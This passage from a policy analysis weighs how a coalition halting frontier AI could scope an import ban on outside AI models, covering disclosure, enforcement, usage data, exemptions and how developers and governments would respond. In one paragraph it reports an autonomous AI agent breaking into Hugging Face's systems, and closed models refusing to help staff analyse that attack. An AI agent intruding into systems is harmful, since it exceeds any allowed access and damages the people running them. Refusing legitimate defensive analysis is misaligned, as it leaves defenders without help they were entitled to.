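In November, the Trump administration was considering a requirement that companies disclose information that now comes out by accident. According to Reuters, the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the plan, which would "name and shame" companies on their own websites. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

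Investigators in Congress depend heavily on what firms reveal. Before the two committee chairmen wrote to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, Anysphere's Cursor had confirmed that it used Kimi, and a DoorDash co-founder had said that the company sent some tasks in an internal system to the same model family. A firm that had not disclosed which model it used would have been less likely to get a letter.

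A halt coalition would need this disclosure duty to enforce a rule based on the base model's origin, or a conduct rule that covered everything built on a racing developer's models. It would also need the duty under a compute rule wherever a firm had adapted someone else's model. It would not need it for a country rule based only on the seller, or for a conduct rule that covered only what a racing developer sells itself. Testers applying a capability rule could in principle manage without it, but they could use a list of which products contain which models to decide where to start.

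The American proposal would give a coalition too little information for most of these purposes. A notice that a company uses Qwen identifies the maker, which is enough for a country or conduct rule, but not the version. Qwen models range from those small enough for a phone to one with 2.4 trillion parameters. To apply a compute or capability threshold, officials would need to know the exact model, any further training it had received, and who supplied it.

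The photo-app vendor can disclose only what its supplier tells it, so the duty to disclose would have to start with the firm that first adapted or hosted the model and pass down the supply chain, as it does under the federal contract clause. Even then, only a leak or an audit would expose a firm that lied. Firms have more reason to lie when the truth would bring public shaming, so a coalition might get more honest answers from a confidential register than from a website notice.

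### Whether origin is the easiest fact to check

Supporters of a country rule can point out that the United States needed neither a benchmark nor an estimate of training compute to act against DeepSeek. Officials put the company on a list and left contractors to check their purchases against it. They have also used the same Act against suppliers from other places. The first order under it, in September 2025, named Acronis, a Swiss data-protection company, according to LexBlog. The Pentagon has used it against an American firm, Anthropic, according to a July alert from Mayer Brown (2026). Supporters can add that a vendor nearly always knows which model it downloaded, even if it doesn't know how much compute went into training it.

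The reply is that a developer's name is easy to check only when the developer sells the product itself, as with hosted services like the chatbot in case A. Once a domestic firm has downloaded the weights, the seller, the servers and the brand are all domestic. Officials then have to investigate the firm's engineering to find out whose model it uses, and a country rule becomes as hard to enforce as the alternatives. In Composer 2's case they would also have to decide how much further training makes a Chinese model American.

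A ban that covers foreign models inside domestic products is hard to enforce, as critics argue. Supporters are right that a ban based only on the seller is easier to enforce, but it allows domestic products built on foreign models, such as Composer 2. A coalition can't have both easy enforcement and wide reach, but it could get some of each by banning outside developers' own services by name and testing only the strongest domestic products for capability, whatever their origin.

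The Acronis and Anthropic orders also weaken the case for a ban based on country of origin, because they show that a list of named developers works equally well whatever the reason for naming them. A coalition could instead publish a list of uncertified developers. Buyers would find this conduct rule no harder to follow than a country rule, though inspectors would have more work to do.

### A trial audit of software suppliers

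Both sides are guessing how often suppliers know and disclose which models are in their products. To find out before choosing a scope, a coalition could pick 300 software products at random and ask each supplier to name every model inside, with its version and source. Auditors would then check the answers against each product's code, contracts, server records and model weights.

If the auditors found outside models in 60 products and suppliers had disclosed the models in 45 of those products, questionnaires would have caught 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The auditors should also record how long it took to establish the origin, training compute and test scores for each product, to replace the guesses in the table above with measurements. A few volunteers could hide an outside model to show how much the auditors overlook.

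If suppliers had named nearly all the models they used, a coalition could extend a country or conduct rule to domestic products with a disclosure duty and occasional checks. If suppliers had missed many models because they did not know about them, the coalition could require each firm to pass records to its customers. If concealment were widespread, the coalition would have reason to rely on capability tests or to limit the ban to what outside developers sell directly.

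The American government could run a cheaper version now. Its contractors must already report any DeepSeek product they find, so officials could audit a sample of contractors that reported none and count the products they missed.

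## How much ordinary software and research each scope would block

Until a coalition runs an audit like that, the best evidence of how much people rely on outside AI comes from two platforms that publish usage figures. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Hugging Face counts how often people download and adapt open-weight models.

### How widely people use Chinese models

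OpenRouter processed 252 trillion tokens between 23 and 29 November 2026. According to etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026), the Chinese models in its weekly ranking handled 165.94 trillion of them, or 66%, and the American models handled 13.94 trillion, or under 6%. The ranking lists only nine models, and the other 72 trillion tokens went to models outside it, many of which may be American. The Chinese share also varies from week to week. It was 53% the week before, calculated from figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

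The Chinese lead also depends on whether usage is measured in tokens, requests or spending. For 5–11 October, Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* counted tokens and put the ranked Chinese models ahead of the American ones by more than four to one. For the same week, Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) counted requests and put Chinese companies at 48%, against 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that premium vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times more. At 20 times the price, the American models' 13.94 trillion tokens in late November would have brought in more revenue than the Chinese models' 165.94 trillion.

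OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. It handles roughly three trillion tokens a day, compared with 140 trillion in China alone, according to SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from a Shanghai university newsletter. Its customers are developers who chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably quicker than most to try a cheap model. Its figures also exclude purchases made directly from a provider, such as a bank buying from OpenAI.

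Within that group, price seems to explain most of the shift. Chinese models accounted for 58% of the tokens that American firms processed on OpenRouter by mid-July, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Dong-A Ilbo reports that DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, against $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, a firm that sends 5 billion input tokens a month would pay $750 for DeepSeek, $10,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol or $20,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that its chief executive told CNBC this saves millions.

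Large companies use these models in ordinary work, including Airbnb in its customer-service agent and DoorDash in an internal system, but neither company has published what replacing them would cost. Reuters lists American open-weight alternatives, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron. A strict origin rule might block some substitutes too. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of Hugging Face's mid-year report, says most American open releases above 100 billion parameters are themselves built on Chinese models.

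On Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen family is the usual starting point for people adapting a model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen's share of new derivative models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, and had stayed at 40% or more since May 2025. The report counted adaptations of about 1,500 mainstream language models, excluding repackaged copies and those with five or fewer downloads. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in total, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000.

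Most of these derivatives probably matter little to anyone's business. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports that 85.6% of all models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Download counts can overstate or understate a model's use, however. Automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve millions of customers counts as one download.

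### A coalition without the United States

Comparable figures for European and Asian firms' use of American models are hard to find, but the shortage of leading models from countries other than the United States and China suggests heavy dependence. National Law Review cites one count in which American and Chinese organisations made all 50 top-ranked foundation models. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35, and no other country with more than eight. France's Mistral comes closest to a third option, but its flagship tests as a strong open-weight model, not a frontier one.

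If a coalition of middle powers barred all AI from non-member states, it would lose both American and Chinese products. In the week to 22 November, six of OpenRouter's nine ranked models were Chinese and three were American, so a country rule would have barred all nine. Many national alternatives would also have trouble, because more than a third of the sovereign AI projects that start from an open model use an American one.

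Governments use outside models themselves. The French state runs Albert API, a service that lets public bodies connect their own software to a choice of models. Mendès France (2026) reports in *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* that the service supports more than 70 public projects and handles over 100,000 requests a week, and that in October its models included Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and, on trial, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The project and request figures don't show how much of the work went to the Chinese models.

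### What each scope would catch

Small models do most of the routine work inside other software, such as search, tagging and document processing. According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models that state their size, while those above 100 billion account for about 1%. One small model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare passages, was downloaded about 1.55 billion times in seven months.

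A country-of-origin rule would treat small models the same as frontier chatbots. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in the year to March 2026, according to Hugging Face (2026). About half of all downloads are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear base. Officials would struggle to assign these models a country, and would have to either allow them or ban them by default.

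A compute rule at 10^24 FLOP would block very few small models. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 9 billion parameters would need about 18.5 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold, more than DeepSeek used for V3. Lambert and Brand found that models under 10 billion parameters make up about 75% of downloads in their sample. If the coalition later lowered the threshold to 10^22, the same model would cross it after 185 billion tokens, and the ban would cover much ordinary language software.

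| Scope rule | Spam filters, translation and similar features | Older open models | Academic work | Security research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Bars those from outside sellers, and outside models in domestic products if origin follows the model | Bars them without a date exemption | Stops it if the ban covers use | Stops it if the ban covers use |
| Compute, 10^24 FLOP | Bars very few | Bars large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 | Blocks work on large models | Blocks work with large models |
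| Capability | Bars almost none | Bars the strongest | Blocks studies of the strongest models | Removes the most useful tools |
| Developer conduct | Bars those that racing developers sell, and perhaps those built on their models | Depends on whether the rule covers free weights | Same | Same |

The effect on universities depends as much on which act is banned as on the scope. If the coalition bans only sale and hosting, a laboratory can still run downloaded weights on its own computers. A ban on use would prevent this and stop other researchers from rerunning the laboratory's published experiments. Even CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 would have needed an exemption from a ban on use, since its staff had to run the Chinese weights.

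Security researchers have more to lose under a capability rule than most software users do. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack code with closed frontier models, but the models refused because of their safeguards. The AI Wire reports that the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own computers. The 20% limit on ExploitBench in the earlier example would have blocked GLM-5.2.

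A second case suggests a smaller loss. Boursorama's *Les modèles d'IA chinois contribuent à détecter les failles de chiffrement* reports that researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China recorded 556 flaws in proposed Chinese encryption standards during the first two months of testing. They credited Chinese models with 63 of the flaws, including 56 found by Z.ai's model, and judged 25 of the 63 critical. Nearly nine in ten of the findings therefore did not come from Chinese models, and the systems tested were experimental.

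Chinese companies have also begun to reduce their new models' offensive cyber skills while improving their defensive ones. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Tencent removed cyber-attack functions from its Hy4 model before release. If others do the same, more Chinese models will pass a capability test and remain useful to defenders, though people may restore some of the removed skills by further training models with open weights.

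A vague rule can also block more than intended, because sellers may withdraw products they aren't sure it allows. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that after the American order of June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Under a rule based on a model's origin, a cloud company that couldn't tell which adapted models came from Qwen might similarly drop any it was unsure about.

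### One firm under each rule

A hypothetical insurance broker with 300 employees in a member state uses a frontier chatbot from an outside developer that has not halted. It also runs a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model from the same developer, which the broker's staff have tuned to sort customers' emails. The developer trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3×10^23 FLOP.

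The broker also pays for twenty software subscriptions:

- Eight come from vendors in non-member states. Two of these have no AI features. One is a coding assistant from the chatbot's developer, running on its frontier model. The other five, including a spam filter and a translation tool, contain models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Two of the five vendors use the racing developer's open weights and three trained their own on a handful of chips.
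- Twelve come from vendors in member states. One of these, a contract-drafting tool, sends text to the racing developer's frontier model over the internet. Three run its small open-weight models on their own servers. The other eight contain no outside AI.

The table counts the chatbot, the tuned model and the subscriptions together, 22 items in all.

| Scope rule | Chatbot | Tuned email model | Subscriptions hit | Total |
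|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, looking only at the seller | Barred | Allowed | 7 | 8 |
| Country, including models inside products | Barred | Barred | 10 | 12 |
| Compute above 10^24 FLOP | Barred | Allowed | 2 | 3 |
| Capability threshold | Barred | Allowed | 2 | 3 |
| Conduct, only what racing developers sell | Barred | Allowed | 2 | 3 |
| Conduct, everything racing developers make | Barred | Barred | 7 | 9 |

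The seller-based country rule covers the contract tool because its vendor buys an outside hosted service. The vendors of most of the other subscriptions could swap the model or switch off the AI feature, so the broker would lose a function more often than a whole program. The email model would be harder to replace because only the broker's staff can do it, and they would have to tune and test a new one.

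The three narrow rules give the same total for this broker, but that would change over time. A compute threshold that fell by a factor of 3 each year would drop below the email model's training compute after about five months. The conduct rule's total could fall to zero if the developer accepted a verified halt. In a middle-power coalition, American vendors might supply most of the broker's subscriptions, which would raise the totals for both country rules but leave the compute and capability totals about the same.

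### Exemptions, grace periods and licences

A coalition that chose a broad ban could use exemptions to block less ordinary software and research. The simplest would cover small models: "The ban does not apply to any open-weight model with fewer than 1 billion parameters." Anyone with the file can count the parameters, whereas only the developer knows the training compute. Under the broadest country rule, this clause would cut the number of items the broker loses from 12 to four. A limit of 10 billion would also exempt the email model, leaving three.

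The higher limit would let in dangerous models too, such as the 7-billion-parameter student in the distillation example, which was trained on a much stronger model's outputs. Either limit would also keep a racing developer in the market. theCUBE Research argues that Qwen's range of sizes lets a software developer move from a small local model to a large hosted one within the same family, so exempting the small ones would give Alibaba a way to keep future customers.

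A narrow-use exemption could read: "The ban does not apply to a product that performs one listed task, such as translation or spam filtering, if its users cannot direct it to do anything else." Without the second condition, a seller could offer a frontier model through a translation page, where a user might get it to write code. Officials would have to test whether users could make each doubtful product do other tasks, and a racing developer could still earn money from the exempt ones. Use is similarly hard to police under the American chip-access rule's exemption for recommender systems.

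A separate exemption could cover older models: "The ban does not apply to an open-weight model that was public before 1 January 2026." This would spare a lot of software. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded between January and August, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. The exemption should cover only files that officials can identify by their hash, since the provider of a hosted service can offer a new model under an old name.

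The date clause also has to cover further training. If any such training resets a model's age, the broker loses its exemption the first time it updates the email sorter. If it never does, someone could turn a strong old model into a much stronger one. A coalition could allow further training up to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP, counting all rounds together. Unless the exemption also had a size limit, it would admit some of the most capable open models of 2025. It would also do little for firms that follow the newest releases, because Hugging Face found that interest in a new open model lasts only about six weeks on average.

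Grace periods delay the ban so that firms can find replacements, as the connected-car rule did for manufacturers. A coalition might allow 30 days for frontier chatbots and a year for small models inside other software. Vendors could be required to tell customers which models they use by the end of month three and replace them by the end of month nine, leaving customers three months to test the result. Central platforms can move faster because one team can replace a model for every project that relies on it. The managers of France's Albert API, for example, planned to delete Qwen3-Coder on 31 October and pointed its users to DeepSeek V4 Flash.

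A long grace period for frontier products would defeat the ban's safety purpose. MIRI thinks the nearest Chinese company might need about six months to catch up with a paused United States. A one-year grace period would last about twice that long, and the company could keep earning from members throughout.

Licences suit cases that no general exemption covers. A university or security team could apply to use a barred model for a named project, on isolated computers whose logs inspectors could read. The waivers in section 1532 work roughly this way. But a licensed laboratory could still distil the model or use it for forbidden research, and the paperwork would be harder for small teams than for large ones. Delays would be a particular problem in security work. In June the American government took two weeks to exempt trusted partners from its order against Anthropic, and staff analysing an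 attack can't wait that long.

### Open models and dependence

Advocates of open models would object to most of these bans. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the growth of open models to lower cost and to users' wish to inspect them, change them, keep data private and control how they run. Hugging Face adds that governments can adapt open weights to local data and run them on domestic hardware, reducing their reliance on foreign clouds. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this view, but the attack on its own systems is a good example of the cyber-defence argument, because its staff needed a model that no outside company could stop them from using.

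Other analysts see dependence as the larger harm. Brookings warns that middle powers could keep their formal sovereignty while losing practical control over defence, health care and industry. The National Law Review reports that President Macron made a similar complaint at the G7 summit in June about American power to "turn off the switch". Chinese supply isn't guaranteed either, since Alibaba presented the latest version of Qwen without releasing its weights, and Beijing's draft export rules might keep more models in China. Firms could still use the copies they have, but those would fall further behind if there were no newer versions to download.

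Brookings wants middle powers to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, transport and other systems where it matters who controls the operator, and it does not conclude that they should bar outside models generally. In other uses, it supports using American or Chinese open weights if firms can adapt them securely and cheaply. It also recommends keeping open models as a fallback in case a government cuts off a closed one. Concern about dependence is therefore a better reason to ban foreign models in critical uses than to remove the broker's spam filter.

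A coalition still has a reason not to wait. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, officials would have another 66,000 to 77,000 derivatives to sort after a year's delay.

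## How outside developers and governments would respond to each scope

Members give up useful software under any of these rules, and much of the benefit depends on how outsiders respond. An outside developer can halt, move, lobby its government or sell something the ban does not cover. Its government can join the ban, ignore it or retaliate. The scope of the ban determines which responses are worthwhile.

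### A developer's choice

Suppose an outside developer earns $10 billion a year (R) and makes 40% of its sales in member states (m), so it earns $4 billion a year there (mR). Halting would cost it $3 billion a year (k), the profit it expects from stronger models minus what it would save by not training them.

Under a country rule, the company loses the $4 billion and has $6 billion left. If it halts on its own, its earnings fall to $3 billion, and the coalition still bars its products because its government has not joined. If it moved the whole company to a member state, it would have to obey the halt there, and if moving cost the equivalent of $2 billion a year, it would earn 10 − 3 − 2 = $5 billion. The company does best by staying and continuing to train. It can also lobby its government to join, which would bring back $4 billion in sales at a cost of $3 billion for halting.

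Under a conduct rule, the company gets all its customers back when it accepts a verified halt. It then earns $10 billion − $3 billion = $7 billion, compared with $6 billion if it keeps racing, so it halts. In general, a developer that cares only about profit halts when mR is greater than k.

Under a compute or capability rule, the company can sell the coalition a smaller model, perhaps one distilled from its best model. If the smaller model keeps three quarters of the company's sales in member states and costs $0.2 billion a year to make, the company earns 6 + 3 − 0.2 = $8.8 billion while it continues training larger models for everyone else. Halting that training would cost it $3 billion without letting it sell anything more to the coalition.

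The table shows the company's most profitable response as the coalition's share of its sales changes.

| Coalition's share of sales (m) | Country rule | Conduct rule | Compute or capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Races, earns $8.0 billion | Races, earns $8.0 billion | Races, earns $9.3 billion |
| 40% | Races, earns $6.0 billion | Halts, earns $7.0 billion | Races, earns $8.8 billion |
| 60% | Moves and halts, earns $5.0 billion | Halts, earns $7.0 billion | Races, earns $8.3 billion |
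| 80% | Moves and halts, earns $5.0 billion | Halts, earns $7.0 billion | Races, earns $7.8 billion |

The conduct rule starts to work when m, the coalition's share of the company's sales, passes 30%, and the country rule when it passes 50%. The compute or capability rule never makes the company halt, even if the coalition buys nearly everything it sells. It therefore affects what a developer sells to the coalition but not what it builds. A conduct rule can change what a developer builds, and so can a country rule, though less reliably because the developer must move or its government must join the coalition.

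A coalition may well be too small for either producer-based rule to work. If AI sales followed GDP, the middle-powers agreement could start with m at about 20%. China, a much larger economy than most, accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue in early 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

The cost of halting, k, matters even more. The coalition can take away at most the developer's whole revenue, R, so no import ban will stop a company whose k exceeds R. A company that saw a one-in-ten chance of a product worth $200 billion a year would value that chance at $20 billion a year, twice what this developer earns. A board that feared the race would put k much lower, and might need only a modest commercial reason to stop.

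### What each rule encourages short of a halt

A compute rule makes research on efficient training more valuable to outside developers, even though the halt is meant to stop that research. A capability rule encourages developers to remove dangerous skills from their models, as Tencent did with Hy4, or to hide those skills.

A conduct rule gives developers a reason to pretend to halt. Suppose the company in the example gets its certificate at m = 40%, then trains in secret for a year and saves the $3 billion. If inspectors catch it, the coalition bars it for five years. It then races openly and earns $6 billion a year instead of the $7 billion it would have earned honestly, a total loss of $5 billion. Cheating pays unless the chance of being caught is above 60%. With m at 80%, each year of exclusion costs the company $5 billion, so a 12% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. A larger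 coalition could therefore deter cheating with less thorough inspections.

### Chips redesigned to fit under a limit

Nvidia's response to American export controls is the best evidence of how a company reacts to a technical threshold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China chips around the connection-speed test. Officials removed that test in October 2023.

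The 2023 rule added a threshold for performance density, meaning a chip's performance relative to its size. Export Compliance Daily reports that a chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 on the official performance measure, or 1,600 if it was also dense enough. Without the lower figure, a buyer could have combined three chips that scored 1,600 to match one restricted chip. BIS described the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds" and required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips just below the limits. The broader restrictions also covered more ordinary products, including some high-end gaming chips.

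Nvidia then designed the H20. An analyst quoted by Mobile World Live estimated that it had about 14% of the H100's computing throughput. An H100 scores roughly 16,000 on the official measure, which would put the H20 at about 2,200, below the 2,400 at which the rule's lower tier of restrictions began for less dense chips.

In April 2025 the government also stopped unlicensed sales of the H20. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) notes that Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with export rules. The new requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of them, according to the company filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. Officials had returned to a kind of test they had dropped 18 months earlier.

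As the model predicts for a product-based rule, Nvidia sold weaker products in the restricted market and kept developing stronger ones for customers elsewhere. Nobody had asked it to stop developing them, so the episode doesn't show how a company would respond to a conduct rule. The controls partly achieved their aim, because Chinese buyers got much weaker chips. But officials took a year to respond to the A800 and H800 and another 18 months to act against the H20. An AI developer could probably adapt faster, since distilling a model does not require a new chip design or time in a factory.

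Export controls may also lead the target country to replace its suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long complained that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out, according to Fortune (2025). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a coalition that denied outside states chips as well as access to its market would have to expect them to look for other suppliers too.

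### When a government would join

A government counts losses across its economy, including those of companies other than the developer. Suppose the developer's home country also has 100 small software vendors that train no frontier models. Each earns $200 million a year and, like the developer, makes 40% of its sales in the coalition. A country rule would cost the vendors $8 billion, bringing the country's total loss to $12 billion. Joining would cost $3 billion for the developer's halt plus whatever the government thinks its strategic position is worth. If that is $5 billion, joining costs $8 billion, which is less than $12 billion, so the government joins.

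Under a conduct rule, the small vendors keep their customers because they need no certificate. The country loses $4 billion if the developer races. If the developer halts, the country loses no sales in member states, and its government has almost no commercial reason to join. Exempting compliant firms therefore weakens the pressure on governments, but the coalition benefits because the laboratory halts even if the government never signs anything.

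Which rule stops the training depends on how much the government values its position. If it values its position at $15 billion, joining costs $18 billion, so under a country rule the government joins only if the coalition accounts for more than 60% of sales. Even if the government stayed out, the developer would move to a member state and stop training once that share passed 50%. Under a conduct rule, the developer would accept a certificate once the share passed 30%. But a government that valued its position this highly might well forbid the company to halt, or take over its chips. The conduct rule has its clearest advantage when a government cares too much about its position to join the treaty but not enough to stop its own companies from complying.

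The vendors would also lobby differently. Under a country rule, each would regain $80 million a year if its government joined and would have nothing to halt, while under a conduct rule they would have no grounds for complaint. The frontier developer would support joining at m = 40%, but at 20% it would regain only $2 billion and pay $3 billion, so it would lobby against joining.

### Nordhaus's climate clubs

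The closest economic model of a government's choice comes from climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models a group of countries that each keep a minimum price on carbon emissions and put a tariff on imports from countries that do not. It divides the world into 15 regions, assumes that each joins only if it gains, and tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

William Nordhaus considered a tariff based on the carbon emitted in making each product, which resembles a ban based on a model's training compute or capability. He rejected it because it would be complicated, cover few emissions and persuade few countries to join a climate club. American coal-fired power stations emit a lot of carbon, for example, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so the tariff would barely affect them. Similarly, a compute or capability ban would not cover a frontier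 model that a foreign laboratory uses only for its own research.

Nordhaus preferred a uniform tariff on everything a non-member of his proposed climate club sells to members, because the damage comes from the country's total emissions. He accepted that the tariff would not be proportionate because he thought governments needed a clear choice between joining and staying out. A ban on AI by country of origin follows the same logic.

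His worked example is for the United States, with a carbon price of $25 a ton and all other rich countries taking part. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | Joining | Staying out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff on non-members | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of that gain would not carry over to an import ban. As a member, the United States earns $36.7 billion from trade effects because it charges tariffs on the countries still outside. A ban brings in no tariff revenue, and members lose products they want. Without the $36.7 billion, the United States would lose $1.2 billion as a member and $8.6 billion as a non-member. Joining would still leave it $7.4 billion better off than staying out, but that is only about a sixth of the original gain. Nordhaus considers it an advantage of tariffs that they help the countries imposing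 them, while most sanctions hurt both sides.

In his simulations, no region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, tariffs of 2% or more were enough for full participation, and at $50 a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, and with lower tariffs most preferred to pay the penalty. Cutting emissions becomes much more expensive as the carbon price rises, but the penalty for staying out does not grow.

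A small penalty could be enough to persuade a country with no frontier laboratory to accept a halt, because it would lose little. A country with leading laboratories would probably lose much more, so a small penalty is less likely to persuade it.

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. He left out damage that becomes catastrophic beyond some threshold, which he said would raise different issues. This omission is serious for AI because a single outside project could undo the halt, whereas a climate club missing two countries still prevents most of the emissions.

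Later work suggests that partial exemptions need not make a climate club fail. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) adds a second tier of countries that avoid the tariffs if they charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. With only the United States and the European Union in the first tier, the world cuts emissions by four and a half times as much as it would without coordination. A halt coalition could copy this by admitting AI from states that have not joined but that ban the largest training runs and accept inspectors. But half the effort on carbon brings roughly half the benefit, while a country that stops only its largest runs may still reach superintelligence through more efficient ones.

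### States that expect superintelligence soon

One critic of the middle-powers agreement told its drafters that American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The drafters found this point reasonable. Their proposal concedes that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach.

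A game-theory model helps to show how large a trade penalty would have to be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe two states that each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing brings a 15% chance of losing control of the system if the racer wins, which costs both states C. If the rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause as well when

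C ≥ W ÷ 0.15 × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. For two equal states (P = 0.5) with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, pausing is better if C is above about 1.6, meaning that losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival is racing, a state will pause only if C is above about 8.9. Between those figures, each state wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

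Roussel and colleagues do not include a trade penalty, but one can be added for a state that races while its rival pauses. A penalty worth 10% of a safe win halves the threshold, from about 1.6 to 0.8, but 10% of a safe win could be an immense sum. In the earlier example, a country rule cost the outside country $12 billion a year, or $120 billion over ten years. If its government valued winning at $10 trillion, the penalty would be 1.2% of that and would lower the threshold only to about 1.5. An import ban could persuade a government already close to pausing, but not one confident of a safe win.

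The trailing state has more reason to race. If one state leads by 0.1 on the model's scale, which gives it a 73% chance of winning, it prefers a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.4. Its rival prefers one only once C reaches about 2.8. A coalition that included the leading country might therefore have the most trouble recruiting the states just behind the leader. The model comes from a preprint and treats the race as a single decision by two countries, so these numbers show how the factors interact and do not forecast behaviour.

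*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a state with an 80% chance of winning an AI race might still join a treaty, and that if it refused, the weaker side could offer concessions. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as an equal agreement, that losing and disaster are worth nothing, and that a race has a 30% chance of ending in disaster. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.84, compared with 1 for the agreement. If the chance of disaster is only 10%, racing is worth 1.08 and the leader stays out, though a modest concession or penalty could persuade it to join.

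Supporters of a halt do not claim that lost sales alone would be enough. The middle-powers agreement would let members claim a right of self-defence against extremely dangerous research. Its economic measures are meant to at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. In Article XII of the MIRI draft in *If Anyone Builds It*, the steps that come before sabotage or force include trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI adds that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so a coalition led by those two could threaten much more than the loss of AI customers.

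These replies shift the argument from the ban's scope to the coalition's power. Anyone who gives them also accepts the risk of war with a nuclear-armed state if a middle-power coalition ever used force against a superpower.

A ban that relies on economic pressure may also work too slowly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which computing power keeps growing, so a cheat can reach the frontier sooner and the other side has less time to respond. In its example, cooperation is supportable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome throughout, so each government also has to believe that the other will cooperate. These figures are illustrative, but a ban that works by gradually turning an outside country's software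 industry against its government could take longer than 19 months.

### Retaliation and pressure on single members

A ban that costs an outside country more gives its government more reason to join, but also more reason to retaliate. In the example with m at 40%, the country loses $12 billion under a country rule, $4 billion under a conduct rule if its developer races, and $1.2 billion under a compute or capability rule. A country rule would also strengthen the discrimination complaint Beijing made about the DeepSeek order, because the rule would bar every Chinese program.

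The same critic of the middle-powers agreement warned that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make early defection attractive. Suppose ten members each value the coalition at $15 billion a year, and a superpower can impose tariffs that cost them $100 billion in total. If it spreads the tariffs evenly, each member loses $10 billion and stays. If it instead threatens one member with the full $100 billion, that member leaves before any tariffs are imposed, and the superpower can make the same threat to the next one.

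The coalition could hold together if the other nine members each paid the target of retaliation $10 billion, so that all ten bore an equal share of the loss. Otherwise it would need a penalty of more than $85 billion for leaving. The agreement's drafters intend members to act in unison so that any retaliation falls on all of them. Their proposal does not yet include a way to stop a superpower from singling one out, though they suggested very heavy penalties for defection as a possible remedy. They also argued that members would need to be deeply convinced of the danger, and that a government would be hard to tempt into defecting if it thought even the best outcome of superintelligence was American domination.

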